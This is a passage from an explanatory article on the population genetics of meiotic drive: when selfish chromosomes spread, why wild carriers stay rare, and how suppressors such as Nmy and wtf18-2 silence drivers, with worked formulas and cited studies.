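One event can also contribute to both terms. Suppose a driver destroys every rival gamete and the carrier cannot replace them. The carrier then has half as many offspring, all with the driver, so c = 1/2 and m = 1, and the terms −0.50p and +0.50p cancel. They also cancel if the driver destroys only some rival gametes, because the drop in the number of offspring offsets the driver's larger share of them.

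Killing rivals is therefore not enough to make a rare driver spread in a large population. Something must also make up for part of the loss. For example, a male might have sperm to spare, or the surviving offspring might do better with fewer siblings. A driver that is already common gains even without this compensation, because it removes a noticeable part of the competition in the whole population. The SD males that Chang and colleagues studied came close to the break-even point, with c at about 0.54. Conditions in the wild may favor the driver more or less than those in the laboratory, depending on how often males run short of sperm.

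### A sweep in laboratory mice

A driver has spread this way in laboratory mice without their breeders intending it. The driver, R2d2, is a stretch of chromosome 2 that contains a variable number of copies of a long DNA segment. Female heterozygotes can pass versions with many copies to up to 95% of their offspring, though genes elsewhere in the genome affect this share and can remove the bias.

One of these versions entered the Diversity Outbred colony. Breeders founded the colony from eight inbred strains and manage it to limit selection and chance changes in gene frequency. *R2d2 Drives Selfish Sweeps in the House Mouse* (Didion, Morgan and colleagues, 2016) reports that the version's frequency rose from 0.18 to 0.62 in 13 generations. In 1,000 simulations without drive, the frequency after 13 generations never exceeded 0.26. In a separate cross between two mouse lines, the driver's frequency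 rose from 0.5 to 0.85 in 10 generations, and the driver reached fixation by generation 15. In simulations without drive, the median time to fixation was 184 generations.

The driver was harmful while it spread. Heterozygous mothers with biased transmission had an average of 6.5 pups per litter, while mothers without the driver, mothers with two copies of it, and heterozygous mothers with unbiased transmission all averaged 8.1. The harm therefore seems to come from drive itself, not from other harmful genes nearby. Zanders and Malik describe a female that supports this. Her array had shrunk by chance from about 34 copies to 11, after which the bias disappeared and litters became larger. Because mothers with two copies of the driver had normal litters, the harm should also disappear once the driver is fixed, unlike in the example above.

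Mothers with biased transmission had smaller litters but still passed on more copies of the driver per litter than heterozygous mothers without the bias. SD males did not achieve such a gain in their experiment. But the colonies are weaker evidence that a driver can overcome the harm it does to its carriers, because each breeding pair contributed the same number of offspring to the next generation regardless of litter size. This largely removed selection against the driver and left biased transmission to act almost alone.

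R2d2's prospects are less clear in the wild, where small litters do matter. Didion and colleagues estimate m at about 0.7 and the loss of offspring, c, at about 0.2, and calculate a value of 0.96, just below the threshold of 1 for spreading. The formula (m + 1/2)(1 − c) gives this value if carriers of both sexes lose offspring. But the researchers measured the loss only in mothers. If fathers lose none, the same numbers give 1.06, and the driver should slowly spread.

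The researchers found the driver at an average frequency of 0.14 in the wild mice they sampled, with a range of 0 to 0.67 between populations. Mice from distant places share an unusually long identical stretch of DNA around the driver, which suggests that it once spread quickly between populations. The researchers suggest that smaller litters, modifying genes and the loss of repeat copies may have kept it from spreading further, but they warn that their sample was small and geographically patchy.

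The sweep also threatened to remove the other founders' DNA from a large part of chromosome 2, which would have made the colony much less useful for research. *Diversity Outbred Mice at 21* describes how the breeders used genetic markers to select mice and removed the driver in five generations.

### A driver that kills when inherited twice

Many versions of SD and the t-haplotype are lethal in two copies. Such a driver can spread easily while it is rare, because almost no offspring inherit it from both parents. As it becomes common, more offspring inherit two copies and die, until the deaths balance the gain from drive.

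Assume that heterozygotes pay no cost and that the driver works in both sexes. If a fraction p of sperm and eggs have the driver, then p² of the fertilised eggs get two copies and die. Among the survivors, the fraction of heterozygotes is 2p(1 − p)/(1 − p²), or 2p/(1 + p). They put the driver into a fraction m of their gametes, so its frequency in the next generation is 2mp/(1 + p). The frequency stops changing when 1 + p = 2m, which gives

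p = 2m − 1.

When heterozygotes pass the driver to 95% of their gametes (m = 0.95), its frequency in the population's gametes (p) settles at 90%, and 81% of fertilised eggs die. Under complete drive (m = 1), p approaches 1, so eventually no offspring survive.

SD and the t-haplotype drive only in males, which leads to a lower equilibrium. Let h be the fraction of adults that are carriers. The driver is then in hm of the sperm and h/2 of the eggs, so mh²/2 of the fertilised eggs get two copies and die. The fraction with exactly one copy is hm + h/2 − mh². At equilibrium, carriers must again make up a fraction h of the survivors:

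h(1 − mh²/2) = hm + h/2 − mh².

Dividing by h and rearranging gives mh² − 2mh + 2m − 1 = 0, whose relevant solution is

h = 1 − √((1 − m)/m).

At m = 0.95, about 77% of adults are carriers. Bruck published an equivalent formula in 1957. Keaney, Jones and Holman, in *Sexual selection can partly explain low frequencies of Segregation Distorter alleles*, state the formula as the fraction of chromosomes with the driver. That is half the fraction of carriers, because each carrier has one ordinary chromosome, so their 33% at m = 0.9 matches the 67% of adults in the table. Under complete drive, every living adult would be a carrier, which *High frequency of a lethal gene te in a laboratory stock* also notes, citing Bruck.

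| Transmission share (m) | Largest cost a rare driver can bear, drive in both sexes | Lethal driver, both sexes: fraction of gametes | Lethal driver, males only: fraction of adults | Lethal driver, males only: fraction of adults' chromosomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 9% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 40% | 35% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.95 | 47% | 90% | 77% | 39% |
| 1.00 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

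### Why are wild carriers so rare?

Surveys of wild animals find far fewer carriers than this. Carroll, Meagher and colleagues (2004) use Bruck's work in *Fitness effects of a selfish gene (the Mus t complex)* to expect a t-haplotype in at least 70% of wild mice, but surveys typically find one in 6% to 25%. One survey of 3,263 mice from 63 populations found 6.2%. Large populations often have no carriers. SD should be on about a third of second chromosomes, but a survey of wild fly populations cited by Keaney and colleagues found it on 0% to 8%.

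The formulas assume that a single copy does no harm, so hidden harm to heterozygotes is an obvious possible explanation. Drivers often sit in inversions, where a lack of crossovers makes it hard for selection to remove harmful mutations one at a time. *The metabolic costs of meiotic drive* names this build-up of mutations as a likely reason carriers survive less well in many species, in addition to the fertility that males lose directly when sperm fail.

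In mice, some of the harm from a t-haplotype appears only when the animals have to compete. Carroll and colleagues bred wild mice in cages for two generations, and the frequency of a t-haplotype rose from 9.7% to 15.3%. They then released descendants of these mice into ten large enclosures, about 24 to each, where males fought over territories. After ten months the frequency had fallen from 15.5% among the founders to 9.4% among nearly 2,000 offspring. Drive was about as strong in the enclosures, where heterozygous males passed the t-haplotype to 86% of their young, as in the cages, where they passed it to 88%.

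Carriers reproduced poorly. Ordinary males were about twice as likely to hold a territory as not, while heterozygous males were about twice as likely not to hold one. Territory mattered because males with territories fathered 82% of the pups. Heterozygous males with territories were also more likely to die, as were heterozygous females. Earlier tests had suggested that carriers were more dominant, but in those tests two males met only briefly in a small arena. Observing a settled population for a year probably gives a better measure of carriers' success in the wild.

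The decline may have been steeper than it would be in outbred mice, because half of the founders were the offspring of brother-sister matings, and the t-haplotype seemed to harm these inbred mice the most. Among the others, male carriers had 64% as many pups as ordinary males, and female carriers had 79% as many as ordinary females. With these figures, the formula for a rare driver predicts that each copy leaves about (2 × 0.86 × 0.64 + 0.79)/2 = 0.95 copies, a decline of about 5% a generation, compared with nearly 40% in the enclosures. The experiment was too small to measure the two groups separately with any confidence, but in outbred mice the harm to carriers may roughly cancel the advantage from drive rather than outweigh it.

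A steady decline would also eventually eliminate the t-haplotype, yet it persists. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the balance depends on population size. Drive outweighs selection against carriers in small groups, because there is less competition, and the reverse is true in large ones. This agrees with surveys in which the t-haplotype's frequency averages only about 3% in populations of more than 60 mice.

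By chance, the t-haplotype can take over a small family group completely. The group then dies out because its males are sterile or its young do not survive. If few mice move between groups, such losses can also keep the overall frequency low. Lenington (1991) found that heterozygous males passed on the t-haplotype considerably less often when they mated with females that had just given birth. If such matings are common in the wild, the average m is lower there than in laboratory crosses, which could further reduce the t-haplotype's frequency.

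Wong and Holman (2020), in *Fitness consequences of the selfish supergene Segregation Distorter*, measured the fitness of flies with zero, one or two copies of three SD variants, both as juveniles and as adults. The variants differed in how much they harmed their carriers and in how harmful a single copy was. In some crosses, parents with SD also had less fit offspring, whether or not the offspring inherited SD. Some carriers had unequal numbers of sons and daughters, perhaps because SD also affects the sex chromosomes. When the researchers added these effects on offspring fitness and sex ratio to a population model, the predicted SD frequencies moved closer to the real ones.

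If a carrier passes this harm to all its offspring equally, including those without SD, the harm doesn't change SD's share within the family. It still selects against SD, because the whole family does worse than families without SD.

Keaney and colleagues tested whether SD males also lose out in competition for mates and fertilisation. When a female could choose between two males, carriers of the two variants tested for mating success did as well as control males. But carriers of at least one variant, SD-5, did worse in competition for fertilisation. When a female later mated with a rival, a control male fathered about 8% of her offspring, while an SD-5 male fathered less than 1%. Given the chance to mate again four days later, 76% of females did so after an SD-5 male, compared with 30% after a control male. In fruit flies the last male to mate fathers most of the offspring, so a male whose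 mate mates again loses many offspring.

In the researchers' model, these effects and the death of flies with two copies reduce SD-5 to below 5% of chromosomes, which is within the natural range. But the model predicts 25% to 35% for the other two variants, which showed no clear disadvantage overall. Males carrying one of these two fathered slightly more offspring than control males when they mated second. All three variants came from flies caught in Madison, Wisconsin, and there is no obvious reason to think that only SD-5 is typical of wild SD, so sexual selection is at most part of the explanation for SD's low frequency in the wild.

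Suppressors may account for much of the rest. Chang and colleagues tested 88 fly strains from North Carolina whose chromosomes should have been sensitive to SD. In 74 of them, something reduced SD's share to below 90%. Such reductions greatly lower the frequency predicted by the male-only formula. If suppression brought the average m down to 0.55, a lethal driver would settle on about 5% of chromosomes even if it did no other harm. Suppression seems to be the best single explanation for North Carolina, but it may not hold everywhere, because suppressors are not common in a population in Japan.

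### Drivers that run out of males

A driver on the X chromosome affects the population's sex ratio as well as its own frequency. A male with such a driver has mostly daughters, because sperm with his Y chromosome fail. If drive is complete and doesn't reduce the number of his offspring, he has two daughters instead of a daughter and a son, and both inherit the driver. A female carrier passes it to half her daughters and half her sons, as usual.

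Let f be the number of female carriers and n the number of male carriers. While a driving X is rare, the next generation has f/2 + 2n female carriers and f/2 male carriers. The growth factor λ settles at the positive solution of λ² = λ/2 + 1, which is about 1.28, so the number of carriers grows by about 28% a generation. A driving Y would spread even faster, because every Y is in a male. With complete drive and no harm to its carriers, it would double in number each generation.

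In William Hamilton's 1967 model, an X driver at first makes the population grow, because females produce the offspring and their number rises. Eventually there are too few males to fertilise them all, the population collapses, and the driver dies out with it. Nothing in the driver's transmission slows its spread as this point approaches. If every male had a driver with m = 0.96, the share in Gershenson's flies, there would be 24 females for every male. If drive were complete, the next generation would have no males. The model left out any direct harm from the driver to its carriers and the limits that food and space place on population growth.

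Such extinctions have happened in the laboratory. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, discuss an X driver in the fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that can spread through experimental populations, skew their sex ratio and wipe them out. Males that carry it have no fertile sons. Yet the same driver has existed for more than a million years. Its frequency is about 30% near the US-Mexico border and declines to the north, and it is absent from Canada. This pattern has barely changed in 80 years.

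Suppressors do not seem to be what limits the driver's frequency, since large surveys from the 1940s to the 2010s found none. A shortage of sperm is not a convincing explanation either, because Price and colleagues report that carrier males make fewer sperm but still enough to fertilise their mates, and that females show no sign of running short even where the driver is common. Competition between sperm may matter more, because carriers' lower sperm counts put them at a disadvantage when a female mates with several males. Local extinctions followed by recolonisation could also keep the driver's frequency down.

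Harm to female carriers could keep a driver at a stable frequency more directly. *An X-linked meiotic drive allele has strong, recessive fitness costs* reports that female carriers of the *D. pseudoobscura* driver had fewer offspring and more often failed to reproduce, and that the effects were worst in females with two copies. In a related species, *Drosophila recens*, females with two copies of an X driver are sterile. Dyer and Hall (2019), in *Fitness consequences of a non-recombining sex-ratio drive chromosome can explain its prevalence*, argue that the driver's harmful effects can explain how common it is in the wild. Females with two copies are almost absent while an X driver is rare but become common as it spreads, so the harm to them can stop its spread before the population runs out of males.

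## How do other genes shut a driver down?

Many males of the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* have a driver on the X chromosome, *Dox* (Distorter on the X). It can disable most of their Y-bearing sperm and leave them with more than 80% daughters. Yet these males usually have about as many sons as daughters, because a gene on chromosome 3, *Nmy* (Not much yang), silences *Dox*. Geneticists call the pair the Winters sex-ratio system, after the Californian town where the original flies came from.

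### Finding a silenced driver

The bias first appeared in laboratory lines bred from hybrids of *D. simulans* and a related species, *D. sechellia*. Tao, Masly and colleagues (2007), in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I*, traced it to chromosome 3. Males had too many daughters only if both copies of this chromosome had a certain allele. They reasoned that the allele was a broken suppressor rather than the driver itself. An excess of daughters would not help a driver on chromosome 3 spread, because sons and daughters inherit that chromosome equally often.

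To locate the gene, researchers bred more than 3,000 flies with crossovers in the region and compared the sex ratios of the informative ones' offspring. This narrowed the search to about 2,300 base pairs, where a chromosome that suppressed drive differed from one that did not by only two deletions. The working allele contains a sequence of about 350 base pairs twice, in opposite orientations, and the broken allele has lost one copy.

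The broken allele came from *D. simulans* itself, where it made up 6.1% of the copies in one parent strain. With random mating, about one male in 270 in that strain would have two broken copies, so drive would have been easy to overlook until inbreeding produced lines in which every male had two.

The researchers also found that offspring of the affected males survived as well as others, so the missing sons were not dying. They then mated such males with females whose two X chromosomes are joined together. In this cross, daughters inherit their father's Y and sons inherit his X, the reverse of the usual pattern. The cross produced too many sons, so the shortage is of offspring that inherit the Y, whatever their sex.

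Males raised at 18 °C had up to 93% daughters, compared with about 60% for males raised at 25 °C. The temperature at which the mothers or offspring lived made no difference, so the damage occurs in the developing sperm. Under the microscope, the DNA in many sperm heads had failed to condense.

The team found *Dox* by luck, through an X chromosome that gave a normal sex ratio even in males without a working *Nmy*. Tao, Araripe and colleagues (2007), in the companion paper *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II*, mapped the difference to a deletion of 105 base pairs in *Dox*. At 16 °C, males with a working *Dox* but no working *Nmy* had 97% daughters, while males in which both genes were broken had 54%, and no more abnormal sperm heads than ordinary males. Flies evidently don't need *Dox* to make sperm, and they don't need *Nmy* when *Dox* is missing.

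### A silencer made from a copy of the driver

*Nmy* began as a copy of *Dox*. When a cell reads a gene, it makes an RNA copy and cuts out certain segments, called introns. *Nmy* lacks the three introns of *Dox*, which suggests that an enzyme turned *Dox* RNA back into DNA that was then inserted into chromosome 3. Part of the insert later duplicated in the opposite orientation.

This reversed repeat is essential for silencing. Its two halves can pair, so RNA from *Nmy* folds back on itself into a double-stranded hairpin. The enzyme Dicer-2 cuts the hairpin into pieces about 21 units long. The protein Ago2 binds these pieces and uses them to find and destroy matching RNA, including the RNA of *Dox*. This process, called RNA interference, prevents the cell from making much Dox protein but leaves the *Dox* gene intact.

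In 2007 the researchers could only infer this mechanism from the structure of *Nmy*. Vedanayagam, Herbette and colleagues have since provided direct evidence in *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs in silencing de novo sex chromosome conflict* (2023). When they deleted *Nmy*, *Dox* RNA rose in the testes, and about 90% of the males' offspring at 18 °C were daughters. The team detected a tagged version of the Dox protein in males without *Nmy* but not in ordinary males. When they gave the males without *Nmy* a wild-fly X chromosome that naturally lacks *Dox* and a closely related gene, *MDox*, the sex ratio returned to normal.

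How the Dox protein harms Y-bearing sperm is less clear. It resembles a protamine, one of the proteins that pack sperm DNA, but the tagged protein was mostly outside the nucleus, and sperm in males without *Nmy* still took up ordinary protamine. No one has identified the target on the Y chromosome.

*D. simulans* has a second hairpin silencer, *Tmy* (Too much yin), which mainly acts on two other relatives of *Dox*, *PDox1* and *PDox2*. Males without *Tmy* were sterile, but an X chromosome lacking *Dox* and *PDox2* restored their fertility. It is uncertain whether the *PDox* genes are drivers, since a gene gains no transmission by making a male sterile. In males without *Nmy*, losing one of the two copies of *Tmy* did increase the share of daughters, but *Tmy* can also silence *Dox*, which may be enough to explain the increase.

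### Copies and silencers in three sister species

*D. simulans* and its two closest relatives, *D. mauritiana* and *D. sechellia*, separated only about 250,000 years ago, and *Dox*-like genes have since multiplied on their X chromosomes. The copy numbers in the table come from Presgraves and colleagues, and the silencers come from *Rapid evolutionary dynamics of an expanding family of meiotic drive factors*, a comparison of the three genomes by Vedanayagam, Lin and Lai.

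| Species | *Dox*-like genes on the X | Hairpin silencers on other chromosomes |
|---|---|---|
| *D. simulans* | 5 | *Nmy*, *Tmy* |
| *D. mauritiana* | 12 | *Nmy*, *Tmy2* |
| *D. sechellia* | 12 | *Tmy2*, a cluster of small *Tmy*-like hairpins |
| *D. melanogaster* (a more distant relative) | 0 | None of these |

Nearly all the copies sit next to blocks of a particular repeated sequence, which probably helped them spread along the chromosome. The silencers differ between species in line with the genes present. For example, *D. sechellia* has no close counterparts of *Dox* and *MDox*, and it has no *Nmy* either. Its own hairpins produce small RNAs that match the *Dox*-like genes it does have. This pattern is consistent with new groups of drivers repeatedly favoring new silencers, but the evidence comes mostly from matching sequences, and nobody has shown that most of these copies drive.

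The need for a match also means that a silencer can leave other drivers unaffected. *An X-Linked Sex Ratio Distorter in Drosophila simulans* describes males that carried working copies of both *Nmy* and *Tmy*, yet 80.5% of their 4,208 offspring were daughters. Their X chromosome evidently had a driver that neither silencer affects.

### Other ways to stop a driver

Maize may have a silencer similar to *Nmy*. The driving chromosome Ab10 needs a cluster of motor-protein genes called *Kindr* to move one of its two types of knob. Some ordinary chromosomes carry *pseudo-Kindr*, six shortened, defective copies of *Kindr* in an inverted arrangement. Presgraves and colleagues report that these copies produce small RNAs that may silence *Kindr*. The evidence they describe is less direct than for *Nmy*, whose removal brought drive back.

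There is direct evidence from fission yeast that a protein can suppress a driver. A *wtf* driver makes both a poison and an antidote, but some *wtf* genes appear to make only an antidote. Bravo Núñez, Lange and Zanders tested whether one of these, *wtf18-2*, could suppress the driver *wtf13* in *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver* (2018). When the fused cell had *wtf13* on one chromosome and no *wtf* gene at the same position on the other, 97% of the surviving spores inherited the driver. When *wtf18-2* was at that position instead, about half of the surviving spores inherited the driver, and fertility was normal.

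Suppression depends on a close match between the two genes. The last segment of *wtf18-2* is identical to that of *wtf13*. The protein made by the standard version, *wtf18*, differs there by a few amino acids and doesn't protect against *wtf13*. But when the researchers removed one short repeat from *wtf13*, it became a new driver that *wtf18* could suppress. Eickbush, Young and Zanders (2019), in *Killer Meiotic Drive and Dynamic Evolution of the wtf Gene Family*, found that *wtf* genes also gain and lose repeats in nature, and copy segments from one another.

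*Nmy* acts before the sperm mature and protects all of them, but *wtf18-2* rescues only the spores that inherit it. *wtf18-2* therefore gains a transmission advantage when a driver is present. Suppose *wtf13* and *wtf18-2* are on different chromosomes, the fused cell has one copy of each, and the poison and antidotes work perfectly. On average, one spore in four gets both genes, one gets only *wtf13*, one gets only *wtf18-2*, and one gets neither and dies. Each gene is then in two of the three survivors. The driver's transmission share falls from 1 to 2/3, while the suppressor's rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

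An ordinary chromosome can also escape a driver by losing the driver's target. This is strictly resistance rather than suppression, because the change occurs on the rival chromosome itself. Direct evidence shows that a short block of the repeated DNA called Responder protects fruit-fly sperm against the driver Segregation Distorter (SD). A reasonable inference is that SD is why some wild chromosomes have short blocks, because a resistant chromosome keeps sperm it would otherwise lose. Shortening the block could also be harmful, since repeated DNA of this type has roles in genome structure and chromosome segregation (Larracuente 2014, *The organization and evolution of the Responder satellite*).

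Centromere drive has to be suppressed differently because the driver may be only an expanded block of repeats, with no RNA or protein to silence. But the proteins that bind to centromeres can change. If a new version of one binds less strongly to the expanded repeats, the driving centromere loses its advantage. This could explain why centromere proteins evolve quickly even though every cell division depends on them. This kind of suppression has the least direct evidence of those described here. Presgraves and colleagues consider it "strongly suggested" in monkeyflowers, where the evidence is the recent evolution of a centromere protein. Fast evolution shows that selection has probably acted on a protein, but it does not show that the new version reduces drive.

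### Why suppressors are often pieces of the driver

*Nmy*, *pseudo-Kindr* and the antidote-only *wtf* genes all resemble the drivers they act against. A small RNA has to match its target, and RNA from a copy of the driver already does. If part of the copy duplicates in reverse, its RNA can form a hairpin and enter the cell's silencing machinery. A *wtf* driver needs even less change, because it may still make a working antidote after losing the ability to make its poison. In either case a few mutations can turn a driver into a suppressor, whereas an unrelated gene would first have to evolve the match.

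The pattern may be partly due to how geneticists search, because a suppressor that looks like its driver is easier to recognize in a genome. In 2018, Bravo Núñez and colleagues counted only three identified suppressors, although researchers had detected suppression in many systems.

Animals silence transposable elements in much the same way. In the cells that form eggs and sperm, short RNAs called piRNAs match the RNA of transposable elements and guide its destruction. These piRNAs often come from sequences derived from the elements. In such defences, many different components identify targets and a common set of proteins silences them, as Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Escalation of genome defense capacity enables control of an expanding meiotic driver*. A new suppressor can therefore work with little more than a new matching sequence.

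*Stellate*, the probable sex-ratio driver in *D. melanogaster*, connects the two defences. Vedanayagam (2025), in *Small RNA-mediated suppression of sex chromosome meiotic conflicts during Drosophila male gametogenesis*, explains that *Stellate*'s suppressor, a set of related copies on the Y chromosome, produces piRNAs. In flies, piRNAs from the mother start piRNA production in her offspring. But mothers have no Y chromosome, so it was unclear how production from the Y could begin. A piece of a transposable element sits next to the suppressor copies, and the mother's piRNAs against that element match the piece and trigger production of piRNAs against *Stellate*.

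Drivers can also evolve from the defence machinery. *HP1D2*, another *D. simulans* driver, belongs to the separate Paris sex-ratio system and is related to *rhino*, a gene that helps switch on piRNA production.

A genome can come to depend on RNA interference as drivers accumulate. *D. simulans* males that lack this pathway are sterile, while comparable *D. melanogaster* males are fertile. *Regulatory logic of endogenous RNAi in silencing de novo genomic conflicts* reports that *D. simulans* has many more young hairpin silencers than *D. melanogaster*. Disabling the pathway strongly increased the activity of genes that the youngest hairpins target, but only mildly affected those that the oldest target.

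### Drivers that stay behind

RNA interference destroys a driver's RNA but leaves its DNA intact. When *Nmy* is present, *Dox* passes to about half of a male's offspring and does little harm, so neither drive nor selection changes its frequency much. A driver suppressed in this way is called a cryptic driver.

A cross can expose it again. Suppose that every fly in one population has *Dox* and *Nmy*, while another population has neither.

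1. A female from the first population mates with a male from the second. All of their sons inherit *Dox*, but they also get one copy of *Nmy*, which is enough to silence it.
2. A daughter of this pair mates with another male from the second population. Half of her sons inherit *Dox*, and half of those do not inherit *Nmy*.
3. A quarter of her sons therefore have an active driver, and they will have mostly daughters.

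This is why drive can appear in the grandsons of a cross when the parents and sons seem normal. Geneticists discovered *Tmy* in a similar way, by breeding *D. simulans* flies that carried a piece of chromosome 3 from *D. mauritiana*. *D. mauritiana* has no *Tmy* there, and these males had low fertility and too many daughters.

Presgraves and colleagues point out that a cryptic driver must either evolve a new way to drive or decay, because selection does not preserve a driver that no longer gains from working. *Dox* may already be decaying, since many wild flies carry X chromosomes that lack it. If it disappeared, selection would no longer preserve *Nmy* for silencing it, and a population that lost both could become vulnerable if *Dox* returned. Interbreeding could bring it back, as the region that contains *Dox* and *MDox* has moved between *D. simulans* and *D. mauritiana* relatively recently.

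### A suppressor that took 800 generations

The butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina* shows how long a suppressor can take to appear. Many of these butterflies carry *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live inside cells and pass to offspring only through the egg. Some strains kill male embryos. Like an X driver, these strains leave a population short of males, though they are not meiotic drivers. In Independent Samoa there were about 100 females for every male in 2001, and the bias had lasted for at least a century.

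A mutation that keeps sons alive should spread very quickly under these conditions, because each surviving male can father many offspring. Once a suppressor reached Samoa, the sex ratio returned to 1:1 between 2004 and 2006, within roughly 20 generations. Yet several populations had gone 800 to 1,000 generations without a suppressor. Reynolds, Hornett and colleagues (2019) tested whether suppression took so long to evolve because it needs mutations in several parts of the genome at once, in *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina*.

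Researchers crossed an infected female from the Philippines, where every butterfly has the suppressor, with a male from French Polynesia, where none do. They then mated a daughter with another French Polynesian male. Female butterflies have no crossovers, so the daughter passed on her chromosomes whole. Every surviving son therefore had to carry the Philippine version of any chromosome essential for suppression. Chromosome 25 was the only one whose Philippine version appeared in all seven sons tested. The sample was small, but one surviving son without a given Philippine chromosome is enough to show that males can survive without it. A separate cross found no sign of a suppressor on the Z, the butterflies' counterpart of the X.

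Earlier work had traced suppression to one part of chromosome 25, where all 60 surviving sons had inherited the Philippine version, so the delay was not due to a need for changes on several chromosomes. Harm from the suppressor is also a poor explanation, because models predict that even a very harmful one would spread when over 90% of females are infected. Reynolds and colleagues therefore suggest that suppression requires either several mutations within that region or a single mutation of a very rare kind. In other butterflies and moths the region contains *doublesex*, a gene that helps determine sex, and perhaps few changes to such a gene can save males without disrupting their development.

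## When does the rest of the genome win, and when does it fail?

A driver that leaves its carrier with fewer offspring also reduces the transmission of nearly every other gene in that carrier. Genes on other chromosomes reach half of the surviving offspring with or without drive, so they share the loss and gain nothing from the bias. The biologist Egbert Leigh argued in 1971 that these genes will usually prevail because there are so many of them. In his argument, a mutation that suppresses a driver will tend to spread wherever it arises outside the driver's own stretch of chromosome, and most of the genome lies outside it. Scott and West trace the name for this idea, the "parliament of genes", to Leigh's book *Adaptation and Diversity*.

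James Crow thought this was "mainly responsible for keeping the Mendelian system honest" (quoted in Veller 2022, *Mendel's First Law*). But a shared loss does not guarantee that a suppressor will evolve, because a suitable mutation has to occur and has to do less harm than it prevents.

### When suppression pays

Scott and West built a model to find out how far Leigh's argument holds for "trait distorters", selfish genetic elements that gain transmission by changing a trait of the organism, such as the sex ratio of its offspring. Suppose that a distorter has spread to every member of a population and reduces each one's number of offspring by a fraction c. A mutation on another chromosome then silences the distorter, but itself reduces the number of offspring by a fraction a. An organism with this suppressor has 1 − a offspring for every 1 − c that the others have. While the suppressor is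 rare, its frequency therefore changes by a factor of (1 − a)/(1 − c) each generation, so it spreads if a < c. With c = 0.25 and a = 0.05, it becomes about 27% more common each generation.

Scott and West expect *a* to be very small for a silencer like *Nmy*, which destroys the driver's RNA before the cell can make much protein from it. If so, a distorter can escape suppression only by doing very little harm.

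The distorter's fate then depends on when the suppressor acts. If the suppressor is active only in organisms with the distorter, it lowers only their fitness. The distorter no longer has a transmission advantage to make up for this, so it disappears. If the suppressor is always active, it lowers fitness equally in organisms with and without the distorter, and the distorter can persist as a cryptic driver.

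Selection also tends to make distorters strong enough for suppressors to spread. In one version of the model, a distorter of strength k reaches a fraction (1 + k)/2 of a heterozygote's offspring and reduces the number of offspring its carriers have by a fraction k/2. Slightly stronger distorters can keep replacing weaker ones until k = 1, when carriers lose half of their offspring. But a suppressor that reduces its carriers' offspring by 10% spreads once k exceeds 0.2, when the distorter reaches only 60% of a heterozygote's offspring. In simulations of this version, distorters and suppressors both became stronger at first, and then the distorters vanished.

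Distorters still do harm while a population waits for a suppressor. To estimate how much, Scott and West divide the genome into a fraction θ that gains from a particular distortion and a fraction 1 − θ that does not. New distorters arise in the first part and suppressors in the second. If each gene is equally likely to produce either, the wait for a suppressor is θ/(1 − θ) times as long as the interval between distorters. Both kinds of allele spread quickly compared with these waits, so the average distortion over time is about

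kθ/(1 − θ).

Scott and West estimate that about 4% of human genes could gain from an excess of daughters, namely those on the X chromosome and those inherited only through the egg. With θ = 0.04, the average distortion is k × 0.04/0.96, or about 4% of k. In one of their illustrations, the genome has a million places where a distorter or suppressor could arise, each with a one in 100 billion chance per generation. A new distorter would then appear every 2.5 million generations, and its suppressor about 104,000 generations later. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate would shorten both waits in the same proportion, leaving the average distortion unchanged.

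That average combines 104,000 generations of full distortion with about 2.4 million generations of none. It also depends heavily on the assumption that suppressors and distorters arise equally often per gene. If suppressors arose a tenth as often, the average would be about 42% of k.

Some fruit flies fit the model well. Price and colleagues describe how the X driver of the Paris system spread out of southeast Africa over two decades and left populations short of males. Suppressors on the Y and the other chromosomes followed within years and restored the sex ratio. Scott and West also cite experiments in which laboratory populations of two fly species evolved suppression when an X driver was present.

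Scott and West explicitly exclude Segregation Distorter (SD) from their model. SD spreads by disabling rival sperm, and further harm to the fly does not help it spread. A version that drove just as strongly but harmed its carriers less would spread faster, so selection on SD and selection on the rest of the genome both favor reducing that harm. The 4% figure therefore does not indicate how much damage SD, the t-haplotype or a spore killer does. The model does cover X drivers, because a skewed sex ratio still harms the other genes even when every X has the driver.

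### What a gene on another chromosome gains

Genes elsewhere in the genome can still gain by stopping a sperm killer. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, SD males with a strong suppressor had about twice as many offspring as those without one. A gene on another chromosome reaches half of the offspring in either case, so suppression would roughly double the number of copies it passes on. The gain would be much smaller if males had sperm to spare, because losing half of their sperm would then only slightly reduce their number of offspring.

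If the driver is on the X, genes on the other chromosomes benefit from suppressing it in another way. Every offspring has one mother and one father, so in a population with three females for every male, a son has on average three times as many offspring as a daughter. Suppose that each daughter has two offspring and each son has six. A male with an unsuppressed X driver who has two daughters will have four grandchildren, while a male with a suppressor who has one daughter and one son will have eight. The suppressor's advantage grows as males become rarer.

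Suppression can pay even if it does not affect how many offspring or sons a carrier has, because it changes which offspring inherit the driver. Veller analyses a driver D that does harm only in two copies, when it reduces fitness by a fraction s. Let p be the driver's frequency, and let δ = 2m − 1, so that δ is 0 under fair transmission and 1 under complete drive. The advantage of an unlinked suppressor, meaning one that offspring inherit independently of the driver, comes from three quantities:

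1. A fraction 2p(1 − p) of organisms are heterozygotes, the only ones in which suppression makes a difference.
2. In a heterozygote, suppression lowers the chance that an offspring with the suppressor also inherits D from (1 + δ)/2 to 1/2, a reduction of δ/2.
3. An offspring that inherits D from this parent gets a second copy from the other parent with probability p, so inheriting D costs it ps on average.

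Their product is p²(1 − p)δs. Half of the suppressor's association with healthier offspring carries over to the next generation, a quarter to the one after, and so on, which doubles the total to about 2p²(1 − p)δs. With s = 0.1 and a weak driver that reaches 52.5% of a heterozygote's offspring, D settles at p = 0.5 and the suppressor's advantage is only 0.125% a generation. A suppressor that reduced its carriers' fitness by more than that could not spread.

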